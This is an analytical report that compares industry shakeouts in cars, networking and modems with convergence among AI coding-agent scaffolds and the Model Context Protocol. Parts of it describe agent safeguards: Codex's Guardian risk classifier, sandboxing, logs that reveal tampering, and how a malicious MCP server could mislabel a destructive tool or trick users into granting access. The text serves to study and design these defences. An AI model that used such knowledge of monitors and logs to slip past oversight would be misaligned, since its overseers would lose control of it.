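*The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) counts every firm that made cars commercially in the United States from 1895 to 1966. The number of firms entering the industry each year peaked at 82 in 1907. The total number of firms peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to 9 by 1941, although the market for cars grew strongly. Ford and General Motors made 38% of the cars in 1911 and more than 60% in the 1920s. With Chrysler, they made more than 80% after 1930.

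Utterback and Suárez attribute such shakeouts to a dominant design. According to AcaWiki's summary of their 1993 article, *Innovation, competition, and industry structure*, they expected the number of firms to grow until the design appeared and then to fall. Firms that cannot make the common design cheaply have to leave. Whether cars fit this pattern depends on which design is treated as dominant. Ford adopted the closed steel body 16 years after the number of firms had peaked, much too late to have started the decline. The Model T appeared one year before the peak, but it is harder to show that other makers had adopted its design by then.

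Klepper's own explanation needs no dominant design at all. In his model, a firm's average cost per car is:

*c* = *C* − *a* × *g*(*r*) + *e*

Here *C* is a cost common to all firms, *r* is the firm's spending on research, and *a* is how productive that research is. The function *g* rises with spending, but by less and less, and *e* is a random setback that raises the firm's cost. An improvement that saves $1 per car is worth $1,000 to a firm that makes 1,000 cars and $100,000 to one that makes 100,000, so large firms do more research. After one period, every firm can copy the best improvement, which lowers *C* for all of them. Prices fall as the surviving firms expand, and a small firm that suffers a setback can no longer cover its costs. Eventually, newcomers cannot enter at a profit. Because growth is costly and takes time, early entrants have an advantage that later ones rarely overcome.

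The early history of the leaders fits this account. Olds, Cadillac and Buick, which became parts of General Motors, started between 1901 and 1903, and Ford started in 1903. Klepper also found that experience mattered, since employees of successful car makers often left to found firms that did well. He attributes the industry's concentration around Detroit to four strong early companies there and the firms their former employees started.

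Argyres and colleagues attribute the early exits to the unexpected popularity of the Model T. In their account, whether a competitor imitated it, moved to another part of the market or left depended on its adjustment costs relative to its rivals'. Klepper's figures fit this timing, since exits exceeded entries by 1910, but they also fit his own model. Evidence from one industry cannot separate the effect of the Model T from the effects of everything else that changed around 1908.

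Klepper and Simons studied shakeouts in cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. They also considered the theory that shakeouts happen when most firms fail to master a single major invention. According to AcaWiki, they found that individual innovations rarely stood out from general technical progress, which counts against that theory and weakens the case for a decisive design. Product innovation began to decline at about the start of the shakeout in cars and tyres, as Utterback and Suárez would expect, but it increased in televisions and penicillin. Early entrants came to dominate all four industries, and the leaders produced most of the innovations. No theory fitted every pattern, but the one based on returns to research fitted best.

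The length of the car shakeout also suggests that larger firms had an advantage that grew with size. A hit product or a new standard design could explain why firms started leaving in about 1910, but it explains a three-decade decline less convincingly than an advantage that keeps operating. Geroski and Mazzucato, who tested four models on 93 years of data, found the steep early rise and fall in the number of American car makers hard to explain with three textbook models. The cause of the shakeout is still disputed.

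### Ethernet and its rivals

A local area network connects the computers in an office or a building. All the equipment on it has to follow the same rules, so buyers choose an interface as well as a product. On the original Ethernet, a computer waited for a quiet line, sent its message and tried again if the message collided with another. On a token ring, which IBM backed, computers took turns sending by passing around a short message that gave permission.

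In the early 1980s, local area networks competed with the data PBX, a kind of switchboard for terminals and computers. According to figures from the research firm Dataquest in *Appendix A* of History of Computer Communications, revenue from local area networks grew from $63 million in 1982 to $2.8 billion in 1988, while revenue from data PBXs peaked at $143 million in 1985 and then fell. Competition among the network technologies, measured by share of units shipped, was less clear-cut.

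| Technology | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 59% | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| Token ring | 4.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| Other | 36.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% |

Token ring was growing much faster than Ethernet, but its gains came from the smaller technologies, and Ethernet's share barely moved. Ethernet later became the usual choice for wired office networks, though an observer who projected the earlier trend forward might have picked token ring. Engineers have since replaced Ethernet's cables, raised its speed many times over and largely eliminated the shared line on which messages collided. They kept the basic format of the messages, much as QWERTY remained in use when the equipment around it was replaced.

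Modems, which send data over telephone lines, became compatible by two other routes. Hayes, which began selling modems for personal computers in 1978, created a set of commands for controlling them, and later sellers had to make their modems obey the same ones. An international standards body took the lead on faster modems and approved a standard called V.32 in 1985. Competitive V.32 modems took two or three years to arrive, and by then modems with proprietary designs could run twice as fast. Many buyers still gave up some speed for modems that could communicate with other companies' machines, and V.32 products brought in $211 million in 1990, compared with $88 million for their proprietary rivals.

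### Products without a lasting winner

Convergence can also end, as it did for aircraft and motorcycles once people used them for a wider range of purposes. The best-known airliner of the 1930s, the Douglas DC-3, was a metal monoplane with two piston engines. Jets later suited fast long-distance flight, but propellers remained economical on short routes, so one layout no longer served both.

Flash memory cards, which store pictures in digital cameras, went for years without a dominant format. In the early 2000s, cameras used CompactFlash, Memory Stick, SD or xD cards, none of which fitted the others' slots. Sony and Olympus kept their own formats until around 2010. Incompatibility caused users fairly little trouble, because a cheap reader with several slots could transfer pictures from any of the cards to a computer, and most people did not need to move a card between cameras of different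 brands. Several interfaces can coexist when adapters are cheap and each customer uses mainly one supplier's products.

Integrated circuits fitted Utterback and Suárez's model poorly, even in their own work. In a wider review, *Industry Life Cycles*, Klepper (1997) similarly concluded that many industries follow the expected cycle in their early years, but some depart from it substantially, and mature industries show regular patterns that the cycle does not predict.

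### What to look for in agents

These histories suggest several kinds of evidence that would be more informative than a count of companies or a list of common agent features.

| Earlier product | Comparable evidence for agents |
|---|---|
| Remington and other makers gave up hidden typing for Wagner's front strike | Developers replace a working design of their own with a rival's |
| Royal overtook Underwood with a similar machine | The leading product changes, but the architecture stays the same |
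| QWERTY and Ethernet survived new equipment | Tools and saved instructions still work after a change of model or scaffold |
| The closed body changed what car buyers compared | Buyers start to choose agents by a different quality, such as reliability in place of task scores |
| European cars stayed varied | Agents for programming, customer service and laboratory work keep different designs |

Agents are easier to redesign than cars, so a similarity among agents in a single month is weaker evidence of a dominant design than a similarity among cars was. Ford needed nine months and thousands of new machines to replace the Model T, but a developer can rewrite an agent's loop, send it to every user and restore the old version the next day. The evidence would be stronger if the similarity lasted through many releases, especially after someone had offered a plausible alternative.

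Users can be locked in to a design even when the product itself is easy to change, as QWERTY shows. With agents, the main obstacle to switching may be what other people have built or learned around them, such as tools written for one protocol, models trained on one format for calling tools, and company procedures that assume a particular way of asking for approval. A developer can reduce this obstacle by supporting two protocols at once, much as a card reader has several slots. That helps a newcomer gain users, but it also lets an old interface stay in use long after most developers prefer another.

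Klepper's argument about research could apply strongly to agents, because a company can spread the cost of an improvement over millions of users without building anything more for them. But in his model, competitors take one period to catch up with an innovator. When a developer publishes a scaffold's source code, that period may shrink to days, leaving the inventor little lasting advantage. Private research, such as the training of a leading model, can still favour the largest firms. A few firms could then dominate the market for agents through their models, even if scaffolds remained varied and easy to copy.

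## Are agent scaffolds becoming alike?

Most popular coding agents now run the same basic loop, and their developers increasingly copy one another's features. The agents still differ in how they store history, choose between models and limit damage. The evidence comes mainly from four studies published in 2026, which examined how agents work rather than how well they perform. Rombaut compared 13 open-source coding agents along twelve dimensions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven agents, including Anthropic's closed product Claude Code. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) followed the development of three scaffolds that began from opposed philosophies. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu Wei, 2026) surveyed 70 projects, many of them outside coding. The samples overlap, with six of the eleven agents in *Harness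 Engineering* also among Rombaut's 13, so the studies corroborate one another less than their number suggests.

### One loop, with additions

Researchers call the basic cycle a reason-and-act loop, or ReAct. It is the main control structure in seven of Rombaut's 13 agents.

| Main control | Agents | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-and-act loop | OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Codex, OpenHands, Cline, SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent | The model chooses each action until it finishes or runs out of budget |
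| Separate phases | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | The scaffold moves the work through set stages, such as searching and then repairing |
| Tree search | DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools | The scaffold tries several actions from the same point and compares them |
| Fixed pipeline | Agentless | Ten scripts run in order, with no feedback to earlier stages |
| User-led rounds | Aider | The user picks the files and starts each round of edits |

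The seven agents in the first row have about 90% of the group's GitHub stars and include the five agents with the most. Apart from Aider, the agents in the other rows have about 3,000 stars or fewer. Stars are a poor measure of use, but they suggest that most of the variety is in agents that few people run. Rombaut also removed near-duplicates from the sample, which makes agents look more varied than they would in a random selection.

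Rombaut identifies five building blocks of agent loops: the reason-and-act loop, a cycle of generating code and repairing it after tests, planning before acting, retrying from the start, and tree search. Eleven of the 13 agents combine several of them. Aider waits for the user to start each round, but then runs tests by itself and sends any errors back to the model. SWE-agent can make several complete attempts, each with its own reason-and-act loop, and have a reviewing model pick the best. Moatless Tools can run the same single-step code in a simple loop or inside a tree search. Developers can switch between the two with one setting, so the use of either is weak evidence of a commitment to one design.

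The two other studies of leading products found the same loop. Barbaste and colleagues report that all eleven agents they studied use some version of it, nine of them in its plain form. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) took Codex as their reference and found the same core design in Claude Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Goose.

Some of this agreement follows from the definition of an agent, so it is more informative to compare what determines each agent's next step. Rombaut considers this arguably the most fundamental distinction between scaffolds. The model determines the next step in nine of the 13 agents, the scaffold sets the order of the stages in Agentless and AutoCodeRover, and Prometheus mixes these two approaches. In Aider, the user decides. Rombaut cites research in which the fixed pipeline of Agentless matched or beat more autonomous agents on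 SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs. Developers of the most popular agents nevertheless let the model direct the work. A safety check for these agents therefore cannot rely on a known sequence of steps and has to examine each request as it comes.

### Why some parts converge

Rombaut argues that designs converge where outside constraints leave developers little choice, and diverge where nobody yet knows the best answer. Tools are the clearest case of convergence. The agents have between 0 and 37 tools, but every agent whose model directs the work can read, search, edit and execute code, because programming requires all four. Moatless Tools has six separate tools for searching alone, while mini-swe-agent does everything through a single command-line tool. Agents that do similar things can therefore need very different safety checks. A rule against deleting files is simple to apply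 to a tool that only deletes files, but applying it to mini-swe-agent would require working out what each command does.

Scaffolds have also become more alike in how they handle edits, because models make fewer mistakes when they quote the text to be replaced than when they use line numbers or a standard patch format.

Rombaut includes isolation among the converging dimensions, but the convergence is mainly among agents built for benchmarks. Five of the 13 agents run inside Docker containers, which give a program its own separate set of files. Agents that people use interactively take many other approaches. Codex uses operating system controls, Cline saves a copy of the project after each tool use so that changes can be undone, and Aider relies on the user to review its edits. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI as having no isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues list a built-in sandbox on three operating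 systems. They read different versions, and one may have recorded the default while the other recorded an option.

Hu Wei found similar variety across 70 projects. About 17% had no isolation, 45% ran tools in a separate process, 31% used containers and 7% used WebAssembly, a format that can restrict what a program may access. These figures are approximate at best, since no whole number of projects out of 70 rounds to 45%. Even so, permissions and sandboxes appear to have stayed varied while the loop became common, as expected from their low pleiotropy.

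### Why others still differ

Context compaction, the shortening of a long history, is Rombaut's main example of divergence. Some agents keep the history from growing too long. Prometheus keeps a separate history for each stage and clears it before a retry, and AutoCodeRover limits its searches to 15 rounds. Others let the history grow and then summarise it. Gemini CLI calls the model again to check whether the summary left out anything important, and Cline lets the model request a summary.

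Leading products look more alike when their designs are described in general terms. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and the closed product Cursor all replace a session's history with a shorter version. When the history grows too long again, they shorten that version along with whatever has been added since. They do this because writing a new summary from the full history for every query would take too much money and time. For a session of 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that each 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

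When any of these agents summarizes its earlier context, a detail lost in the summary stays out of the model's input afterwards. Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction service by giving it 15,000 items and telling it that later questions would only be about whether an item was in the set. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. The task was artificial and the study covered one service, so the result does not show how often agents forget instructions in ordinary work.

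Products still differ in how they compact their history, according to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of agents that maintain software over time. Claude Code compacts at about 80% of a 200,000-token window, and the compaction runs on Anthropic's servers. Codex compacts at about 90% of a 272,000-token window and uses a model that OpenAI trained to continue across several windows.

These cases suggest a limit to Rombaut's explanation. The size of the context window is an outside constraint, just like the need to edit files, yet it led scaffolds to converge only on the general method. A constraint seems to make designs alike only when it leaves one practical solution. Rombaut also proposed the explanation after seeing which dimensions had converged, so a better test would be to use it to predict which will converge next.

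Agents also store their history differently. Aider overwrites older messages when it summarises them. OpenHands keeps every event and builds a shortened view for the model, so someone can replay the session even after that view has been heavily shortened. This difference affects whether anyone can investigate a mistake later, even if both agents behave the same way while they run.

Most of the 13 agents can use more than one model, usually to save money by giving routine work to a cheaper one. Gemini CLI passes each request through as many as seven rules and classifiers to choose a model. Codex was the only one of the 13 to use a separate model for safety. This model, Guardian, scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and Codex blocks calls that score above 80. Claude Code, which Rombaut excluded because its source was not public, now has a classifier with a similar purpose. Two leading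 products may be moving toward the same safeguard, but that is too few to establish a trend.

### Three scaffolds from opposed starting points

Showing that agents are becoming more similar requires evidence from more than one date, so Dai studied the code and change histories of three scaffolds. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, designed deepagents to include planning, file access, memory and helper agents from the start. Pi's developers wanted the smallest useful scaffold, with four tools and a prompt of about 300 tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built DSH from about 230 plugins so that even the loop can be replaced. Despite these differences, Dai found five elements in all three.

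| Shared element | What it means | How the scaffolds do it |
|---|---|---|
| A plain loop | Developers do not compete on the loop itself | Pi's loop file has 796 lines and DSH's has 515; deepagents uses a loop from LangGraph, another LangChain product |
| An append-only session record | The scaffold adds new events without erasing old ones | deepagents summarises without deleting the history, but can rewrite messages during recovery; Pi adds each summary as a new entry; DSH logs everything the model sees |
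| Model quirks as data | Settings for each model are kept apart from the main code | deepagents uses profiles, Pi a catalogue, and DSH adapter settings |
| Progressive disclosure | The model sees short descriptions first and reads full instructions when needed | deepagents lists skills; Pi points to tools with instruction files; DSH selects what to show during the run |
| Explicit extension points | Developers can add or replace parts in defined places | deepagents has three kinds of extension point, Pi uses events and registries, and DSH uses named services |

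The developers approached these elements from opposite directions. LangChain removed the general prompt it had written for deepagents and the explanations of how to use the built-in tools. It also stopped including the planning tool by default, and only the settings for one model still turn it on.

Pi's developers mostly added features for long runs. They had rejected helper agents and compaction, but they later reserved a place for helper agents in the session format, and by August 2026 Pi had two versions of compaction. A 2,941-line specification describes how Pi records a session and resumes after a crash. Pi's core agent package has only 2,368 lines of code, but the project around it has grown to 146,170 lines. The two histories are compatible because better models may need fewer instructions, while a long task can still fail if the computer crashes.

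Dai attributes the similarities to parallel discovery, imitation and code reuse. In parallel discovery, teams reach the same solution for different reasons. For example, Pi's developers adopted an append-only record to recover from crashes, while LangChain wanted to avoid repeatedly saving the whole history. Conventions such as AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for agents, can spread by imitation because the projects are public and their developers know of each other's work. DSH reuses code by installing Pi's own package for connecting to model providers. Only parallel discovery provides independent evidence that a design suits the problem, because imitation and reuse show only that developers thought an existing solution was good enough to adopt.

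The evidence for a common form is suggestive but thin. Dai identified the five elements while reading deepagents and Pi, then checked them against DSH, which partly depends on Pi. The elements are also so broad that a small loop, a replaceable loop and a loop borrowed from another product all count as "plain". Dai worked alone with AI assistance and read DSH less closely than the others. In a companion study now under way, Dai plans to use repeated, blind classification on a larger set of scaffolds.

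Barbaste and colleagues provide some outside support. Nine of their eleven agents use skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, and eight of those nine load the full instructions only when needed. OpenHands loaded them at the start in April 2026 but had switched to loading them when needed by July. Support for the append-only record depends on how it is defined. Barbaste and colleagues list only OpenHands, Pi and OpenCode as building their state from a log of events, but Codex also writes its sessions to an append-only file.

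### Records that outsiders cannot verify

Dai found that none of the three scaffolds produces a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Deepagents saves its state so that it can resume work, and may rewrite messages when it does. Pi's session files remain under the control of the program that creates them. DSH has the most complete record, but it is meant for reconstructing the software's own history rather than proving that history to outsiders.

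An append-only file is not enough, because whoever controls the computer can replace the file. Developers can make changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short code that is almost certain to change if the text does. For each event *e*, the scaffold computes a code from that event and the previous code:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*e*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

Changing one event changes its code and every later code. The log's owner could still recompute the chain, so an outsider must hold a copy of at least one recent code to detect the change. Even then, the chain shows only that nobody altered the record afterwards. The scaffold may still have missed events or recorded them incorrectly.

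In Hu Wei's survey of 70 projects, about 5% had logs designed to reveal tampering, and 40% kept no security log at all. Dai thinks developers have left out tamper-evident logs because their main users, programmers working at their own computers, do not need them. That is plausible, though Dai discloses a research interest in verifiable records, which may have affected the choice to examine them. Regulators and accident investigators have different needs, and a safety standard that merely described common practice would leave them relying on logs that the operator could change.

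### Copying between competitors

Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same agents from April and July 2026 and concluded that convergence was turning into imitation. OpenAI gave Codex's hooks the same names as Claude Code's. A hook is a point, such as just before a tool runs, at which the agent can call a user's own program. OpenAI also added a way to import sessions and settings from Claude Code. OpenHands now accepts Claude Code's plugin format and can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI in place of its own agent. OpenCode looks for skills in Claude Code's folders, so users can switch to it without rewriting their skills.

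Much of this copying is of formats that users' files and habits depend on. Hammond and Blickensderfer similarly supplied QWERTY keyboards on typewriters with unusual mechanisms. Copying a format makes it easier for users to switch products and helps the format survive when they do, but the software behind it can remain quite different.

The same study found much less shared code inside the agents. None of the eleven runs on a general agent framework such as LangChain's, so each team wrote its own loop. They search source code with ordinary text search and similar methods rather than by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In Rombaut's sample, however, Prometheus uses LangGraph and Moatless Tools searches with embeddings. Deepagents also runs on LangGraph, so separate loops are common among leading products but not universal.

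Developers are also still experimenting. Barbaste and colleagues catalogue 29 recurring design patterns, but some appear in only one or two agents. They also describe every agent as having a feature that none of the others has in the same form. They had to substantially revise three of their earlier observations in the three months between editions of their study, so similarities between agents today may not last.

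### Closed products and other kinds of agent

Evidence about closed products is weaker. For Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues used a publicly circulated copy of the source code from March 2026, so their July comparison may miss later changes. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) relied on Anthropic's documentation to examine the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that runs on the same closed engine, and lists automatic compaction, hooks, and skills that load on demand. Such documentation can confirm that a feature exists, but usually not how well it works or whether its design resembles a rival's.

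Researchers may soon be able to read the code of fewer agents. In June 2026 Google replaced the open-source Gemini CLI with the closed-source Antigravity CLI for consumers. Barbaste and colleagues describe the version of Gemini CLI they studied as the last major open version in that line. If other companies do the same as Google, studies of open-source agents will become a poorer guide to the products most people use.

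Agents outside coding share some features with coding agents but often differ in others. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works through more than 20 messaging services, supports the same skills as coding agents and passes programming tasks to them. But by default it uses embeddings to search its memory of past conversations, which none of the coding agents does. An assistant may need to find a remark whose wording the user has forgotten, while a programmer can often search for an exact name.

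Hu Wei's survey, which includes personal assistants and research tools, found no common design for the whole scaffold. About half the projects plan through a reason-and-act loop, 35% write a plan first and 15% divide goals into several levels. The projects also vary in how they use helper agents. Thirty per cent have none, and the most common arrangement, a coordinator that assigns work to specialists, accounts for only 18.6%. Hu Wei sorted the projects into five overall patterns:

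| Pattern | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators of several agents | 22 | 31.4% |
| Extensible command-line tools | 18 | 25.7% |
| Lightweight tools | 15 | 21.4% |
| Specialised or research systems | 8 | 11.4% |
| Full systems for large organisations | 7 | 10.0% |

Treating each pattern as a competing design gives a Herfindahl index of 0.23, close to the minimum of 0.20 for five patterns of equal size. Hu Wei expects the variety to last because the projects have different purposes. A small personal tool does not need the approval system of a large company, and its owner may not want to maintain one.

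The survey counts an obscure hobby project the same as Claude Code, so it measures what developers build rather than what people use. The five patterns are Hu Wei's own groupings, and some of the statistics conflict. For example, Hu Wei reports that 89% of projects combine isolation with structured safety controls, but the isolation figures add up to only 83%. The survey is better evidence that designs vary than of how common each one is.

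### Is there a dominant design?

The answer depends on the test and on which part of the scaffold one examines.

| Test | Evidence for scaffolds |
|---|---|
| One design has more than half of new sales for four years (Anderson and Tushman) | No sales data exist for each design; the oldest agent in Rombaut's sample dates from June 2023, so none could pass before June 2027 |
| Most products use the same technology in their core parts (Murmann and Frenken) | Popular coding agents share a loop and a general method of compaction, but carry out compaction differently |
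| Developers give up a working design for a rival's | OpenAI copied hook names and DeepSeek reused Pi's code, but neither replaced a whole architecture |
| The similarity lasts through many releases | The direct comparison of versions covers only three months |
| Products for different uses adopt the same design | Hu Wei found several patterns, none with a majority |

The reason-and-act loop is the strongest candidate for a dominant design. It is the main control method in 54% of the agents Rombaut studied and 82% of those Barbaste and colleagues studied. Both figures would pass a 50% threshold if counts of products could stand in for sales. The loop also became common while developers had working alternatives. It can reasonably be called an emerging dominant design for one part of coding agents, although better sales evidence or a few more years could change that judgement.

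The evidence does not show that whole scaffolds are becoming alike. Append-only records, progressive disclosure and compaction are common ideas, but developers implement them in different ways, and the evidence for some of them comes from only a few products. Permissions, isolation and logs, which matter most for limiting and investigating harm, are among the least uniform parts. Two agents that run the same loop can therefore differ greatly in how well they protect a user from the same bad command.

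## Are agents settling on common protocols?

Agents have converged more on how they connect to tools than on how they work internally. Most leading products support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its main competition is from methods that need no tool protocol. Protocols for exchanging work between agents, making payments and proving identity are newer, and there is less evidence that people use them. Even MCP is still changing, and in July 2026 its maintainers replaced the way its connections work.

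### Why a shared protocol saves work

When Anthropic released MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection, as Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explained. If *M* agents each need to reach *N* services, developers may have to write *M* × *N* connectors. With a shared protocol, they add support once to each agent and each service, which takes *M* + *N* implementations. For 20 agents and 500 services, the total falls from 10,000 to 520.

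The saving from a shared protocol depends on having many agents and many services. Two agents and two services need four pieces of work either way, and a single agent gains nothing. The calculation counts only the code that developers write. Each of the 10,000 pairings of agent and service can still behave differently, because two models may respond differently to the same tool description. A shared protocol therefore reduces the work of building connections much more than the work of testing them.

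### How a tool call works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as a coding agent. A server is a program that offers tools or data, on the user's computer or over the internet. The host creates a separate client to communicate with each server. In an example from its documentation, the code editor Visual Studio Code is the host. It creates one client for Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, and another for a server that handles local files.

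Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and security rules. Servers should receive only the information they need and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. A badly designed host could still send a server more information than it needs.

Suppose a user asks an agent what is on the calendar for Monday.

1. The client can ask the server which protocol versions and features it supports. This step is optional.
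2. The client requests a list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal definition of the inputs the tool accepts.
3. The host adds the descriptions to the model's input, and the model outputs a request for one tool with particular inputs.
4. The host applies its permission rules, and the client sends the request to the server.
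5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the host adds to the model's input.

The message in step 4 might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-07" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
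    }
  }
}
```

The server might reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "10:00 Budget meeting" }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The matching `id` links the reply to the request, and `_meta` holds the protocol version and the client's optional features. If the tool fails, the server sets `isError` to true and explains the problem so the model can try again. If the server needs something from the user, such as confirmation of a deletion, it returns a question instead of a result. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

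Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends ("should") but does not require ("must") that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, so a host that runs every call without asking anyone can still conform to the protocol. It does require clients to distrust a server's labels for its own tools unless they trust the server. Without that rule, a client could rely on a malicious server's label that describes a file-deleting tool as harmless.

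### How a server checks permission

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also makes authorisation optional. Servers on the user's own computer normally take passwords or keys from the environment they run in. For remote servers that restrict access, MCP uses OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, which lets a user grant an application limited access without giving the application a password.

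The client first sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server, which handles sign-in. The client opens a browser, where the user signs in and approves access. The authorisation server sends back a short-lived code, and the client exchanges it for an access token, a string of characters that it must attach to every later request. If the agent later needs more access, for example to write files as well as read them, the server can refuse the request and name the missing permission. The client can then ask the user to approve it.

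An MCP server must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not pass them on to other services, which limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token. The token does not show whether the user wanted a given action. For example, an agent allowed to edit files can use the same token to make a correct edit or a disastrous one.

MCP also connects clients and servers that have no earlier relationship, a problem older uses of OAuth mostly avoided because developers registered an application with a service before anyone used it. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, warns that attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. The preferred method now is for the client to identify itself with a web address, where the authorisation server can read the client's description. This links the client to whoever controls the address, but that person may still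 be dishonest.

### From one company to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. GitHub says developers adopted it quickly because they had already run into the problem it solved and because Anthropic published high-quality example servers with it. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it by December 2025. Rivals that adopted MCP could use servers that others had already built, and each new product that supported it gave developers another reason to build more servers.

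Anthropic then gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects. The Stack reports that the payments company Block had been looking for a neutral organization to host its open-source agent, goose. Anthropic wanted the same for MCP, and OpenAI joined them, contributing AGENTS.md, a file that gives agents instructions for a project. JVC also made allies of competitors to establish VHS, but MCP was already popular when Anthropic shared control of it.

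The Agentic AI Foundation launched in December 2025 with fewer than 40 members, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). It had 305 by 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Recent members include Ant Group, Royal Bank of Canada and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Membership is weak evidence of use, because an organisation may join to influence the protocols or learn about them. Small companies can join for $5,000, and approved non-profit and government bodies pay nothing.

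Influence over the foundation is spread much less evenly than membership. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists eight Platinum places, all taken. Each costs at least $350,000 and comes with a guaranteed board seat and influence over the budget and the approval of new projects. Gold members share seats, while Associate members such as NIST have no vote. Nalley, who chairs the board, works for Amazon Web Services.

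A separate group decides what goes into MCP. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, two Lead Maintainers have final authority. They can veto any decision by the other maintainers, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, who steer the specification. Seats belong to individuals, so a company cannot gain or lose one by contract, but maintainers keep their seats when they change employers. Den Delimarsky worked for Microsoft when GitHub wrote about MCP's move to the foundation. By April 2026, when the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced that he would become a Lead Maintainer, he worked for Anthropic. The other Lead Maintainer, MCP co-inventor David Soria Parra, also works there.

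Anthropic employees therefore still have the final say over MCP, even though the company has given the protocol away. Their power is limited because the specification's open licence lets competitors publish their own version, and a change has little effect if OpenAI, Google and Microsoft refuse to implement it. The Core Maintainers also include Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

### How much do people use MCP?

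The most common measure of MCP's use is downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), libraries of code for building clients and servers. Soria Parra reported over 97 million downloads a month in December 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure above 400 million, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project described it as close to half a billion.

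These numbers show that much software includes MCP code and that the amount is growing quickly. They do not measure how many people, servers or tool calls are involved. Automated systems often download a library again each time they test a program, so a team that ran 200 tests a day would add 6,000 downloads in 30 days even if it had no users. A fourfold rise could come from more projects, more testing in each project or coding agents that install software themselves.

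Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August as in January. It did not give the January level, which may have been low. It also reported that Resend, an email service for developers, had passed one million calls in a month, or about 23 a minute.

Honeycomb, which sells software monitoring tools, said in a statement published with the July specification that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month. This figure is more informative because it compares agents with all other users, although Honeycomb's customers are mostly technical and may have adopted agents early.

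All these figures come from organisations that promote MCP or sell products that use it. None gives MCP's share of all the actions agents take through outside tools, which a market-share test would need. Even if MCP had led from its first day, it could not pass Anderson and Tushman's four-year test before November 2028.

### The break of July 2026

Anthropic's engineers first designed MCP for one application communicating with a server on the same computer. The two exchanged details at the start of a session and kept them for later messages. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that this worked badly for large online services, which run many copies of a server and spread requests among them. Each session tied the client to the copy that had started it, unless all the copies shared a store of session data.

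The fifth release of the Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, removed sessions. When the project published the release candidate in May, it called the revision the largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a connection | Client and server exchange versions and features before anything else | Every request includes the client's version and features; the client can ask for the server's directly |
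| Connecting one call to the next | The server can issue a session number that later requests must include | The server returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back |
| Asking the user a question | The server sends the question over an open connection | The server returns the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer |
| Optional features | Extensions exist without a formal process; long-running tasks are an experimental part of the core | Long-running tasks and interactive displays are official extensions with their own versions |
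| Removing a feature | No formal policy | At least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it |

The maintainers acknowledged that the release would break existing software and wrote that they did not intend such breaks to be the norm. Clients and servers can support both versions during the transition, but developers who relied on session numbers have to rewrite that part of their code. PPC Land, an online advertising trade publication, reported that advertising technology companies would have to rebuild their servers.

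MCP's interface between model and tool has been more stable than its connection between client and server. A tool still has a name, a description and a schema, and a client still lists tools and calls them with messages in the same general format. Someone who wrote a calendar tool in 2025 may need to change the code that receives the call, but can usually keep the tool itself. Ethernet's message format similarly outlasted its original equipment.

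The break also gave companies a chance to switch to a rival, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all endorsed the new version instead on the day of its release. Their statements appeared in the project's own announcement, so they are not a representative sample of opinion. Still, large companies seem to have settled on MCP as the place to negotiate changes, though its core has not yet proved stable.

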